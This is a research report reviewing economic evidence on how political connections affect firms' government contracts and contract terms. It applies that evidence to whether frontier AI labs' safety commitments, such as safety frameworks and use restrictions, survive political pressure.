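# Political connections and the survival of safety commitments at frontier AI companies

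## What counts as a political connection, and when has a safety commitment survived?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of them have made safety promises, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or barring customers from certain uses. They also deal with governments, above all the US government, which buys AI, regulates it and can exclude a supplier from government contracts. A company's standing with the people in power might affect which of its promises last. Economists have spent decades measuring what such standing is worth to firms in other industries.

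Five American-owned labs recur in this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built the Llama models, which it let anyone download. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. It changed its name that July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

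### Ties, spending and agreement

*Corporate political connections*, a summary by the business school SKEMA of a review of 176 studies, defines connected firms very broadly, as those whose fortunes could benefit or hurt a powerful political actor. Taken literally, that covers most large employers, so researchers use narrower markers.

The most direct marker of a political connection is a politician on the company's board. Faccio (2002), in *Politically connected firms*, counted a company as connected only if a top executive, or someone controlling at least 10 percent of the votes, sat in parliament, served as a minister or had a close tie to a top politician or party. Of 19,884 listed companies in 42 countries, 532 qualified. This strict rule missed many connections. For example, it counted a friendship only if *The Economist*, *Forbes* or *Fortune* had mentioned it, which excluded George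 Bush's and Dick Cheney's many friends among energy executives. For the United States, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, sorted S&P 500 companies by whether their directors had ties to the Republican or the Democratic Party.

Campaign donations are the most widely used marker of a political connection, because the public record of them goes back to 1980 and covers many firms. American companies donate to candidates through political action committees, or PACs. Another marker is lobbying, meaning paid efforts to influence officials, which involves far more money. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) puts lobbying spending at $3 to $3.5 billion a year over the preceding decade, compared with $200 to $250 million in PAC donations to candidates. Some lobbyists used to work for or alongside the people they now lobby.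 In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014), about 11 percent of the lobbyists whose biographies could be found were former aides, and a little over 1 percent were former members of Congress. A third marker is shared networks. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2017) studies South Korea after Lee Myung Bak was elected president in 2007, and treats a firm as connected if its chief executive had attended the same business school as Lee or had been an executive at the construction company Lee once ran.

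A company can spend money on politics without having a political connection, though the two often go together. In the sample used by Fedaseyeu and Lvovskiy (2018) in *The Value of Corporate Political Connections*, the median corporate donation was $1,205 per candidate, far too little to buy benefits of the size they measured. They read the donation as a sign of other dealings that researchers mostly cannot see, such as drawing a firm's employees into politics. A large sum may also come with no tie at all. A Super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not give to candidates, and it can spend millions supporting someone the donor has never met. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2015), in *Political Connections, Incentives and Innovation*, left Super PACs out of their data because the law keeps that money out of a politician's own campaign. Their results therefore do not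 directly apply to a company whose political money goes mainly through Super PACs.

Agreeing with a government does not make a firm connected either. A lab that wants light regulation will praise an administration that wants the same, and may do well under it, without knowing anyone there. If an official left and a successor with identical policies took over, advantages that come from agreement would continue, while those that rest on a personal tie would fade. Schoenherr's Korean data allow something close to this test. Firms run by the president's fellow alumni won more work from state companies that had just gained an alumnus as chief executive, but nothing extra from those where one alumnus had replaced another. So the tie to the person awarding the contracts mattered more than general sympathy with the new president. Nobody can run this test with one lab and one administration, and ties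 and agreement tend to occur together.

### Favours or information

Economists have two main explanations for why a political connection might benefit a firm. On the favour view, officials direct public money or leniency to firms they know and get something in return, perhaps donations or jobs in a district that matters at the next election. On the information view, officials have to choose suppliers and draft rules with little time and expertise, and someone they trust can tell them which supplier is competent or what problems a rule would cause.

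Faccio and McConnell (2023), in *Political Connections Cause Resource Misallocation*, point out that both views predict connected firms will get more. Counting contracts therefore cannot separate the two views, but looking at how the firm carries out the work sometimes can. If the contract was a favour, the firm should tend to do the work worse or at a higher price, since a better supplier lost out. If officials used the tie to choose well, the work should be at least as good as anyone else's. Schoenherr compared contracts that the same Korean firm carried out for state companies with and without a tie to its chief executive, and the results fit the favour view.

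The evidence on American lobbyists is more mixed. Bertrand and colleagues found that when a politician moved to a different committee, say from health to defense, lobbyists who had donated to that politician tended to switch subjects too. That is hard to explain if their main asset was knowledge of health policy. But among lobbyists with ties to a given politician, specialists were more likely than generalists to belong to the other party, which makes sense if politicians tolerate opponents who have useful expertise. Clients paid a premium for both expertise and connections, but more consistently for connections.

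Neither view settles whether a connection does harm. Faccio and McConnell note that the firms that receive favours might be the best in the economy, and that a politician might use inside information to find the firm that is easiest to exploit. Favours also cost the firm money. In studies summarized by SKEMA, some connected firms overinvested and hired staff they didn't need to help a politician win re-election. Brogaard and colleagues also allow that connections may have little effect because government contracts penalize late or poor work.

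Neither view justifies assuming at the outset that well-connected labs keep more, or fewer, of their safety promises than other labs. If ties bring favours, officials might tolerate a safety limit at a well-connected lab that they would punish at a lab they disliked, or the lab might give up the limit in return for those favours. If ties carry information, a lab with good access could persuade officials that the limit is sensible, or hear from them that it obstructs something important and change its mind.

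### Selection, and three ways around it

Suppose 100 large firms and 100 small ones compete for government contracts. Half of the large firms and a tenth of the small ones win one, and connections make no difference. If 80 of the large firms and 20 of the small ones have connections, then 42 of the 100 connected firms win a contract (40 large, 2 small), compared with 18 of the 100 unconnected firms (10 large, 8 small). Connected firms win more than twice as often, but only because more of them are large.

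Economists call this problem selection. It is easy to correct here, because the gap disappears when we compare large firms with other large firms. But this correction works only for traits that someone has recorded, and nobody publishes data on traits such as managers' patience with procurement forms.

Selection appears to be a serious problem in real data. Bombardini and Trebbi report that 766 of 7,646 US public firms lobbied in 2017, and that those firms had almost four times the sales of the rest. Of the firms that lobby in one year, 92 percent lobby again in the next, so researchers see few firms starting or stopping. Selection can also work in the other direction. *Countering Political Risk With Board Appointments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that a typical-sized rise in a firm's political risk (one standard deviation) makes it 7.7 percent more likely to appoint a politically connected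 director. If firms seek connections when they expect trouble, a simple comparison of connected and unconnected firms could make connections look useless or even harmful.

One solution is to compare firms before and after power changes hands. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, used the 1994 election, when both houses of Congress switched party, and tracked the contracts of firms with ties to the winners and to the losers. Comparing each firm with itself removes the effect of any trait that stays fixed, such as good management, but not the effect of a change in what the government wants to buy. If firms with Republican directors happen to make weapons and a Republican Congress orders more weapons, their sales rise without anyone doing them a favour.

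Faccio and McConnell studied an unusually drastic loss of political connections in Italy after the fall of fascism. In 1941, 80 percent of the 150 largest Italian firms had a politician among their officers or directors. Decrees later barred fascist politicians from office, and only one of the 949 deputies in the fascist chamber sat in the next legislature. Relative to their peers, the firms that lost their politicians earned a return on equity about 9 percentage points a year lower from 1944 to 1950 than they had before. They conclude that these had been weak firms propped up by their connections. The end of a world war makes such effects hard to measure, so they reran the test on the last years of the First World War to check that peace alone did not produce the pattern.

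Close elections offer a cleaner comparison. Suppose two firms each back a candidate, and one candidate wins with 50.5 percent of the vote while the other loses with 49.5. Both firms chose to donate and presumably wanted influence, but something near chance decided which of them gained a connection in Congress. Brogaard and colleagues used House and Senate races with a margin under five percent. For each firm and election cycle, they subtracted the number of narrow losers the firm had backed from the number of narrow winners, so a firm with three winners and one loser scores plus two. They then tested whether higher scores led to more and better contracts. The outcome of a five-point race is not quite random, and the method covers only politicians who came close to losing, who may need donors more than most.

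Studies of sudden deaths cover a different group of politicians, incumbents. Fedaseyeu and Lvovskiy listed 61 members of Congress who died in office between 1980 and 2016 and kept the 23 who died without warning, mostly from heart attacks and plane crashes. Within a week of such a death, shares in firms that had donated to the legislator fell by an average of 0.60 percent relative to the return expected from the wider market. They had not moved unusually in the seven days before. The loss is smaller than the 3 percent gap Pat Akey found between firms that backed winners and firms that backed losers in close races, and Fedaseyeu and Lvovskiy suggest that secure incumbents have less reason to please donors. Share prices reflect what investors believe a connection is worth, however, which may differ from what the firm gains from it. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*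 (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021) examined government contracts directly, around the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians.

All of these designs need many firms, so that the peculiarities of each one average out. Five labs are too few for that.

### What the labs promise, and to whom

A safety commitment is a company's stated promise to limit how it builds, tests, releases or sells AI in order to reduce harm. To examine how politics can affect these promises, it makes sense to sort them by who can change them.

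Safety frameworks are published policies in which a lab says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it without outside approval.

Use restrictions bar customers from using a model for certain purposes. A lab can change the restrictions in its general usage policy on its own, but it needs the customer's agreement to change those in a signed contract. Restrictions on government customers are probably the commitments most exposed to politics, because they limit the same officials whose goodwill the lab may want.

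Labs have also made voluntary pledges to governments, at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A government can complain if a lab breaks its pledge, but it can also lose interest or leave office. The administration that received the White House pledges left office in January 2025.

A legal duty is not strictly a promise, but a legislature can turn a lab's promise into an obligation that the lab cannot revoke on its own. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says that California's SB 53 introduced the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models but gives nobody the authority to decide whether a lab may release one.

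### Three levels of survival

Whether a commitment has survived depends on what one checks. For example, a hypothetical lab, Larkfield, announced in 2024 that it would give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release to see whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Two years later the sentence is still on Larkfield's website, word for word, which anyone can confirm by comparing old and new versions of the page. But Larkfield now calls most of its releases "updates" and gives testers four days with those.

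Suppose instead that Larkfield gives the testers their four weeks every time, even when a rival's launch puts pressure on it to release sooner. Its practice then follows the text of the commitment. Outsiders find this harder to establish, because they depend largely on what the lab and its testers choose to disclose.

Even so, the commitment still depends on Larkfield's managers. A new chief executive could delete the sentence and release a model three days later. The commitment is safer if someone outside the company can enforce it, such as a state attorney general with the power to fine developers who break their published policies, or a customer whose contract includes the four weeks. Rost uses a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that an outside body be able to find out what the company did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rated the labs'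 voluntary commitments as failing all three parts of the test, though the ratings are one analyst's judgment.

A commitment can survive at one level and not at another. Larkfield might delete the promise and keep testing for four weeks out of habit. Or the law might stay in force while the attorney general never opens a case, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was politics, a small budget or a lack of violations. Bombardini and Trebbi describe the same difficulty in research on lobbying, where a firm often wants nothing to happen and there is no event to record when it succeeds.

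Editing a commitment does not always weaken it, since the new text may be stricter or may replace a test that had stopped being informative. Many commitments are also conditional. If Larkfield promises to halt training once a model passes some threshold, and no model has come near it, the text has survived but the company has not yet had to act on it.

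## Do politically connected firms win more government contracts?

A lab would have reason to give up a safety commitment for political goodwill only if it gained something from that goodwill. Economists can measure government contracts more directly than other benefits because many governments publish who won each contract and how much it was worth. Most studies find that politically connected firms win more contracts, but the size of the advantage and the quality of the evidence vary widely. The cleanest comparison comes from Brazilian towns. Studies of defense contracts, which AI labs also compete for, have weaker designs.

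### Changes of power in the United States

Goldman and colleagues found that after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, companies with Republican ties on their boards received considerably more in government contracts, and companies with Democratic ties received considerably less. The pattern held after they controlled for each company's industry. This control only partly rules out the possibility that the new Congress simply had different spending priorities, because two companies in the same industry can sell very different things.

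*Political Connections and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Rocholl, Goldman and So, 2007), an earlier version of the same work, also covered the 2000 election, when the presidency passed from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush. It used hand-collected data on the past political posts of every director at the S&P 500 companies. Contracts again moved toward companies with ties to the winning side. This second test adds limited support because the Republicans gained power both times, so Republican priorities could explain both results. A shift of power to the Democrats would have been a better check.

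Close elections largely avoid this problem. *Political Connections and Firm Value*, by Do, Lee and Nguyen, used close elections for state governor to compare firms whose directors had social ties to the winner with firms whose directors had ties to the loser. Firms tied to the winner gained 3.89 percent in market value and received significantly more state contracts after the election. The gain in value was larger in more corrupt states. It was also larger when the winner was a challenger, which makes sense because firms tied to a re-elected governor already had a connection in office.

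A tie to a single member of Congress seems to help a firm win contracts much less than a tie to a governor does. Brogaard and colleagues found that a firm was only 2 percent more likely to receive a contract for each additional candidate it had backed who narrowly won. A member of Congress is one of 535 and doesn't sign contracts, while a governor runs the administration that signs the state's contracts.

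Where a politician comes from may also matter. A 2026 study by Stephen Ferris and co-authors covered large listed US firms from 1999 to 2019. Firms with access to more local politicians won more federal contracts, and more valuable ones, while access to politicians from elsewhere in the country made little consistent difference. One possible reason is that a local politician has voters whose jobs depend on the firm. But the number of allies a firm has depends partly on how hard it tries to get them. According to the study's press release, *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?*, companies whose influence is declining move their donations toward more electable politicians. A firm that tries hard to gain allies probably also tries hard to win contracts.

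### Why losses count as much as gains

An election can remove a firm's friends from office, but it doesn't make the firm smaller or worse managed. Connected firms that won contracts only because they are large or well run should therefore keep winning them after their friends leave. Firms with ties to the losing side are especially useful to study because they also sought connections, so they probably share many of the traits that set connected firms apart. Those traits cannot easily explain a fall in their contracts after the election.

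Firms outside the United States also lose contracts when their political allies lose power. In *Political Donations and the Allocation of Public Procurement Contracts*, Titl and Geys (2018) matched every public contract in the Czech Republic from 2007 to 2014 with every corporate donation to the major parties. When a regional government changed hands, donors to parties that gained power won more, and donors to parties that lost power won less. In Paraguay, the Colorado Party lost the presidency in 2008 after 61 years in power. In *Political Firms, Public Procurement, and the Democratization Process*, Straub (2014) followed the country's 700 largest public suppliers from 2004 to 2011 and found that the new government punished the firms closest to the old rulers.

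A change of government can also disrupt suppliers in richer countries. *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022), a review, describes work by Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas on the United Kingdom and Hungary, where changes of government brought a marked spike in first-time winners and unexpected losers of contracts. This turnover is weaker evidence of favoritism than the Czech donations, since a government with new priorities may need new suppliers whether or not it favors its allies.

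When a politically connected firm wins fewer contracts after an election, it may have lost an advantage, or the new government may be penalizing it. Suppose a firm with connections in a ministry wins $10 million of work a year, while similar firms without connections win $8 million. If the connected firm drops to $8 million after the election, it has lost its advantage. If it drops to $5 million, the new government is penalizing it for its old connections, and it would have done better to stay out of politics. Straub's result for Paraguay suggests a penalty.

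Close-election studies usually can't separate rewards for backing the winner from penalties for backing the loser, because they compare firms connected to each candidate and leave out firms connected to neither. A $5 million difference between the two groups could be a reward, a penalty, or some of each. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a company deciding whether to take sides at all.

### A surge of defense money

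After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the start of the war in Afghanistan, US defense spending jumped for reasons unrelated to suppliers' lobbying. Pentagon contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in fiscal year 2003. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2022) examines who received the extra money.

Ağca and Igan explain in a 2015 draft how their design depends on the budget calendar. The US fiscal year begins in October, and agencies request their budgets about a year ahead. The Pentagon requested its 2002 budget in the autumn of 2000, so 2003 was the first year whose budget reflected the September 11 attacks. They compared contracts in 2001 and 2003 for firms with and without political ties. As a check, they made the same comparison for suppliers to agencies that had seen no similar shock, such as the departments of Agriculture and Transportation. They excluded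 Homeland Security and the State Department, whose spending the attacks probably affected too. Connected firms gained an advantage over unconnected ones at the Pentagon but not at the other agencies.

Firms that lobbied received 47 percent more in defense contracts after the surge than before, compared with 11 percent more for firms that didn't. For the median supplier, which had $1.9 million in defense contracts beforehand, Ağca and Igan calculate a gain of almost $880,000 if it lobbied and about $215,000 if it didn't, a difference of around $660,000. The corresponding difference was roughly half a million dollars for firms whose PACs had given to winning candidates, and $767,000 for firms with a board tie to the Pentagon, meaning a director who had worked there or in the armed forces, or who had sat on another board with someone who had.

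A firm that spent $13.5 million on lobbying, the most in their sample, to gain the $660,000 in revenue would have lost nearly all of that money, though they describe this as a 5 percent return. Lobbying for a gain of this size is profitable only if it costs little. If the median supplier kept ten cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the extra contracts would earn it $66,000, enough to pay for a modest lobbying effort. The same percentages may not apply to a giant contractor, because the gain appeared mainly among firms with limited capacity.

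The gains associated with lobbying were largest at smaller firms, at firms with poorer operating results, and where contracts received less scrutiny. This counts against the explanation that large, efficient suppliers won more contracts because they could expand quickly in a war, and could also afford good lobbyists. Ağca and Igan conclude that the evidence mostly supports favours as the explanation. They don't rule out a role for information, and a small firm with little experience of Pentagon paperwork may benefit most from a lobbyist who knows how to write a bid.

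The main weakness is that each firm chose whether to lobby. In the 2015 draft, the lobbying figures for the post-attack period covered all of 2001, including the last months of the year. A firm that made something the army suddenly needed might have started lobbying because it saw the orders coming. Only 4 percent of the defense suppliers in that draft lobbied, and fewer than 1 percent had board ties, so the estimates depend on a small and unusual group. The draft reported that contracts at connected firms almost doubled, and argued that the connections caused the increase. The 2022 version puts the advantage of lobbying firms at about one third and says the data do not identify a causal link.

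Outside the United States, *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) examined awards by governments around the world and found that connected firms were more likely to win contracts and won larger ones. Defense firms with former military personnel from the purchasing country in their management won contracts worth around 40 percent more, and the difference was greater if those personnel had held high rank. This is close to the American figure. A similar doubt applies, however, because a firm that already expects a large order from an army has good reason to hire that army's former officers.

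### Brazilian mayors and Ecuadorian officials

Brazilian mayors control their town's budget and appoint the officials who run its tenders. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) studied the mayoral elections of 2008 and 2012 in up to eight states. It looked at firms that had donated to a candidate, firms that had sold the campaign supplies such as leaflets or fuel, and firms with an owner who belonged to a party in the candidate's coalition. Within each group, it compared firms connected to narrow winners with firms connected to narrow losers over the next three years.

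About 41 percent of donors to candidates who narrowly lost won a contract from the town, and donating to a narrow winner raised that chance by 15 percentage points. For campaign suppliers, the chance rose 12 points from 31 percent. For firms whose only tie was an owner's party membership, it rose 2 points from 10 percent. Among firms that won contracts, donors to the winning side also received a 72 percent larger share of the town's budget than donors to the losing side, and the difference was about 40 percent for the other two groups. The estimates of contract size are less certain than the estimates of the chance of winning a contract.

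The study's method fits a line to the results on each side of a tied vote and measures the jump between the lines at that point. For donors, the lines drew on races with margins of up to about 20 points, so some of the "close" elections were not very close. When Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto used only races within 10 points, the estimate hardly moved, at 14 points, but it became so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. The result for campaign suppliers is more robust. That sample had 126,473 firms, compared with 6,322 donors, and the estimated effect stayed between 11 and 13 points however wide a range of races they used.

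The timing also suggests that the mayor mattered. Before the 2012 election, firms on the two sides won contracts at similar rates. The gap opened once the new mayor took office, peaked in the second or third year and faded after the term ended. A lasting difference in quality between the firms would not have produced this pattern. The extra work did not increase the firms' staff or wages.

The data do not include losing bidders, so the winning candidate's friends may have won a larger share of their bids or bid more often. Towns with close races were also smaller and had smaller budgets than the rest, and many of the connected firms were retailers. The study is good evidence that connections can win contracts, but it gives little indication of how much they would be worth to a large technology company selling to a national government.

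*Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugués, Brugués and Giambra, 2020) tests this question in Ecuador without using elections. It counts a firm as connected from the year a major owner, or that owner's sibling, first took a public job. The study followed 6,030 such firms and 22,997 contractors that never gained a connection. About 195 in every 1,000 firms won a contract in a given year before the connection, and about 223 did afterwards. Part of this rise came a year before the official record of the new job. Brugués and colleagues think some officials filed their paperwork late, but they accept that something else could have caused the early rise.

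The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Setting | Comparison | Result for connected firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | US, 1994 election; listed companies | Firms tied to the winning and losing parties, before and after | Contracts rose for winners' firms and fell for losers' | The government's priorities changed too |
| Do and colleagues | US states; firms with directors tied to candidates for governor | Narrow winners and narrow losers | More state contracts; firm value up 3.89% | Covers only closely contested states |
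| Ferris and colleagues | US, 1999–2019; large listed firms | Firms with access to more or fewer politicians | More federal contracts with more local allies; little effect from national ones | Firms choose their allies |
| Ağca and Igan | US, fiscal years 2001–2003; defense suppliers | Firms with and without ties, before and after the surge | About one third more for firms that lobbied | Firms choose whether to lobby |
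| Cumming and colleagues | Worldwide; government suppliers | Firms with and without ties | About 40% more in defense with ex-military managers | Firms may hire officers because they expect orders |
| Titl and Geys | Czech Republic, 2007–2014; corporate donors | Donors to parties gaining and losing regional power | Contracts rose and fell with the party | A party's donors may sell what it wants to buy |
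| Straub | Paraguay, 2004–2011; 700 largest suppliers | Before and after the ruling party's defeat | Firms closest to the old rulers lost out | One exceptional change of power |
| Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto | Brazil, 2008 and 2012; firms tied to candidates for mayor | Narrow winners and narrow losers | Chance of a contract up 2 to 15 points | No data on losing bidders; small towns |
| Brugués and colleagues | Ecuador, 2009–2017; 29,027 contractors | Before and after an owner's family gained a public job | Chance of a contract up 2.8 points, from 19.5% | Part of the rise came before the recorded date |

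### Where officials have a choice

Ecuador awards small public works contracts by lottery among the firms that qualify, so officials cannot influence who wins. Brugués and colleagues found that a new political connection did not improve a firm's chances in these lotteries. In auctions, the chance of winning rose by 18 percent from a base of 6.3 percent. For contracts that leave officials more discretion, including those they can award without competition, it rose by 24 percent from a base of 13.8 percent.

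The lottery result helps to rule out other explanations. If firms won more contracts because they were growing, or because an owner had learned from a public job where to find government work, they should also have entered and won more lotteries. The check is imperfect because the lottery covers only small building jobs, which many of the firms may never do. The difference between auctions and discretionary contracts is also fairly modest in relative terms. Officials evidently have some discretion even in auctions, perhaps because someone has to write the specification that bidders must meet.

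In the Czech Republic, Titl and Geys found that donors' gains and losses came through the less restrictive award procedures. *Partisan Procurement* (2020) covers US federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 and distinguishes agencies by how much say political appointees have. The more politicized offices were the most likely to award contracts without real competition, and only politically responsive agencies awarded more of these contracts in battleground states. After the White House changed party in 2009, only the more politicized agencies replaced more of their suppliers. However, that was the only change of party in the period, and new policies would most naturally require new suppliers in the offices closest to the president.

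Officials need some freedom to choose the winner, whether they are doing connected firms a favour or using better information about them. An effect concentrated in contracts where officials have this discretion is therefore good evidence that connections influence awards, but it doesn't show whether they make the awards worse.

For AI labs, this suggests looking at how governments buy their models. Ecuador buys standard goods from the lowest bidder and uses more subjective scoring for goods that are hard to compare. Frontier models are hard to compare because no two labs sell the same product, so the officials who choose between them probably have a good deal of discretion. Few companies can build such models, though, so unlike a Brazilian mayor buying fuel, an agency that needs the best one may have to buy it from a lab its political leaders dislike.

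Officials can also create their own freedom to choose suppliers. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines public purchasing in Colombia, where officials have more choice of supplier for contracts below certain values. In mayors' administrations, the surplus of contracts priced just under the small-purchase limit was 44 to 51 times the number normally expected there. Mayors who had won narrowly did this about as much as those who had won easily, so the threat of losing the next election does not seem to have restrained them. The study matched too few winning firms to campaign donors to show whether these contracts went to politically connected firms. It cites Gulzar and colleagues (2025), who had the full donor records and found that such contracts did reward donors.

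## Do connections change the terms of a contract?

Politically connected firms seem to get easier contract terms, most consistently through renegotiation, when officials and the supplier change the terms after signing. The terms cover the price, the deadline, how closely officials check the work and what happens if it goes wrong. The government sometimes gets worse work from connected firms.

An AI lab can also write limits on use into a contract, such as a clause that bars a government customer from using the lab's model for mass surveillance. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard rules out such clauses. The economic studies measure money, deadlines and oversight rather than limits on use, so they are only indirect evidence of what connections might do for a lab.

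### Three versions of one study

Brogaard, Denes and Duchin's finding about price changed across the three versions of their work on US federal contracts. The 2015 draft used close elections and covered 104,661 contracts worth at least $1 million each, which 1,223 listed companies won between 2000 and 2012.

Brogaard and colleagues found that a firm's contracts were 6.7 percent larger at signing for each additional politician it had backed who narrowly won an election. With each such winner, the firm was also 1.3 to 1.8 percent more likely to win a contract with less competition, and 0.8 to 1.2 percent more likely to get one with weaker incentives to do the work well and on time. When officials renegotiated a contract, the firm was 2 percent more likely to get more money. These effects are small, but some were several times larger when the winner sat on a committee with influence over government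 purchasing. Backing one of those politicians made a firm 5.5 percent more likely to win a contract with less competition.

Two of these results are hard to interpret. A contract can be larger because the government is overpaying or because it is buying more. The result on incentives depends on how the draft defines them. It counts six types of contract as having incentives, including one that covers the firm's costs and adds a fixed fee, which gives the firm little reason to save money. It leaves out the ordinary fixed-price contract, under which the firm pays for any cost overrun. Some of the firms with "weaker incentives" may have had fixed-price contracts.

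*Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) again uses close elections and adds a measure of contract monitoring. Connected firms were 2.1 percent more likely to get contracts with weaker monitoring, and their contracts were still larger at signing.

The version published in 2021 used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians instead. This time Brogaard and colleagues found that connected firms bid low and then renegotiated the amount, the deadline and the incentives in their favor. The new method measures the effect of losing an ally rather than gaining one. Resignations are less random than sudden deaths, since a politician might resign over a scandal that also involves the firm.

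If connected firms charged more from the start, an auditor could find favoritism by comparing prices at signing, but that comparison makes them look like a bargain if they bid low and collect more later. Boston College's *Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020), a short notice from Duchin's university, explains the low bids as a way to make the award look fair.

The results on initial contract amounts seem to conflict, so neither is very reliable. Both could be true if connected firms win bigger jobs and bid low for them. The finding that connected firms do better in renegotiation is more reliable because it appears in all three versions.

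### How a low bid can pay off

Government contracts are often renegotiated. In the data for the 2016 draft, 72.8 percent of contracts changed after signing, and the average contract grew from $4.0 million at signing to $12.1 million by completion. Much of the increase was presumably for extra work, but with so many changes, an unjustified increase could easily go unnoticed.

*Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships*, by Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, models this behavior among private firms that provide public infrastructure. The model predicts that firms in a competitive market make unrealistically low offers and expect to break even through renegotiation. A firm that expects more from renegotiation than its rivals do can underbid them.

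Suppose two firms, Lowell and Marsh, compete to build a computer system for a federal agency. Marsh is less efficient, but its ally in Congress makes it much more likely to get a $2.5 million price increase later for no extra work.

| | Lowell (unconnected) | Marsh (connected) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | $10.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Bid | $10.5 million | $10.0 million |
| Chance of a $2.5 million increase | 20% | 80% |
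| Average increase | $0.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Average final price | $11.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Average profit | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |

The agency chooses Marsh because its bid is $500,000 lower, but on average it ends up paying $1 million more than it would have paid Lowell.

If Marsh's ally dies before the bidding, Marsh's chance of an increase falls to 20 percent. It would then have to bid $10.5 million to break even and $11.5 million to make its usual profit, so Lowell would probably win. If the ally dies after Marsh has signed at $10 million, Marsh can expect to lose $500,000. If political help matters, an ally's sudden death should lead a firm to bid higher on new contracts and win fewer increases on old ones.

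The example greatly exaggerates the effect of one ally. In the 2016 draft, each additional narrow winner made a firm only 1.9 percent more likely to get an increase. A firm would need many allies, or unusually powerful ones, to have an advantage close to Marsh's.

Because contracts change so often, a use restriction that an AI lab negotiates at signing may not last. The lab could announce the restriction with the contract and give it up a year later in an amendment that nobody outside reads. A political connection might help the lab keep the restriction, just as it helps other firms keep an easy deadline. But officials may be less willing to grant a use restriction as a favour than a price increase, because taxpayers pay for the price increase while the restriction binds the officials themselves.

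### Worse work in South Korea

A higher price could be worth paying if connected firms did better work. Schoenherr checked this in South Korea, where records of construction contracts include delays, financial problems and building mistakes. After his election, President Lee Myung Bak put people from his networks in charge of many of the state companies that award public contracts. Schoenherr studied 42 of these companies and 59 private firms with ties to the same networks. The private firms' yearly public contracts grew by an amount equal to 3 percent of their assets.

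Private firms did worse work for state companies after becoming connected to them. When a state company's new chief executive came from the same network as a private firm's chief executive, its contracts with that firm were about 40 percentage points more likely to run into problems and about 20 points more likely to increase in cost. Poor management throughout a firm cannot explain this, because the comparison is between contracts of the same firm.

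A connection could lead to worse work because the state company might choose a firm that is wrong for the job, or because it might supervise a suitable firm too loosely. To separate these explanations, Schoenherr looked at contracts that state companies had signed just before their new chief executives arrived. An unconnected executive had chosen the supplier, but a connected one was in charge while the supplier did the work. These contracts had no more delays or mistakes than others, so loose supervision was probably not the cause, although they did have more frequent cost increases.

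The connections therefore caused harm in two ways. State companies gave connected firms work they could not do well, and then agreed more readily to pay them extra. Schoenherr roughly estimates that choosing the wrong firms accounted for three quarters of the cost.

Connected firms in Korea did not bid lower than others, whereas those in the published American study did, possibly because the Korean firms' allies ran the companies that chose the supplier, so the firms didn't need a low price to win. Few American firms have a tie as direct as an old schoolmate in charge of the company buying from them, so the Korean effects are probably larger than a typical donor could expect in the United States.

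Evidence from the Czech Republic also suggests that governments pay connected firms more. *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Baránek and Titl, 2020) found that favoritism toward these firms raised contract prices by 8 percent of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. On a job estimated at $10 million, that is an extra $800,000.

### A favoritism index for US contracts

Researchers rarely have records of quality as good as Korea's, so some look for warning signs in how officials award contracts. Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2022), in *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, built an index from seven of them:

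- only one firm bid
- the agency did not advertise the contract on the federal website
- the agency did not hold an open competition
- the agency negotiated directly or asked only selected firms for quotes
- officials changed the contract after signing
- the supplier had a link to a tax haven
- the supplier had appeared on an official list of barred contractors

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, an agency may get one bid because only one firm makes what it needs. Fazekas and colleagues therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to signs that tend to occur together. The first four signs received large weights and the other three almost none. In practice, the index measures how open the competition was. It captures little about renegotiation, so it cannot be used to test the finding that connected firms bid low and collect more later.

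They applied the index to about 440,000 contracts from 2004 to 2015, each worth more than $180,000. To measure a firm's donations, they added up what its employees had given to federal candidates and parties. They compared contracts for the same type of product from the same government office, in the same state and the same two-year term of Congress.

They report that raising donations from $10,000 to $5 million increases the index by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would move an average contract from the 50th percentile to about the 60th if the index follows a bell curve. This effect is modest for a 500-fold increase in donations. Their main regression implies a slightly smaller effect of 0.20 standard deviations, since the index rises by 0.032 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of donations, and a 500-fold increase raises the logarithm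 by 6.2.

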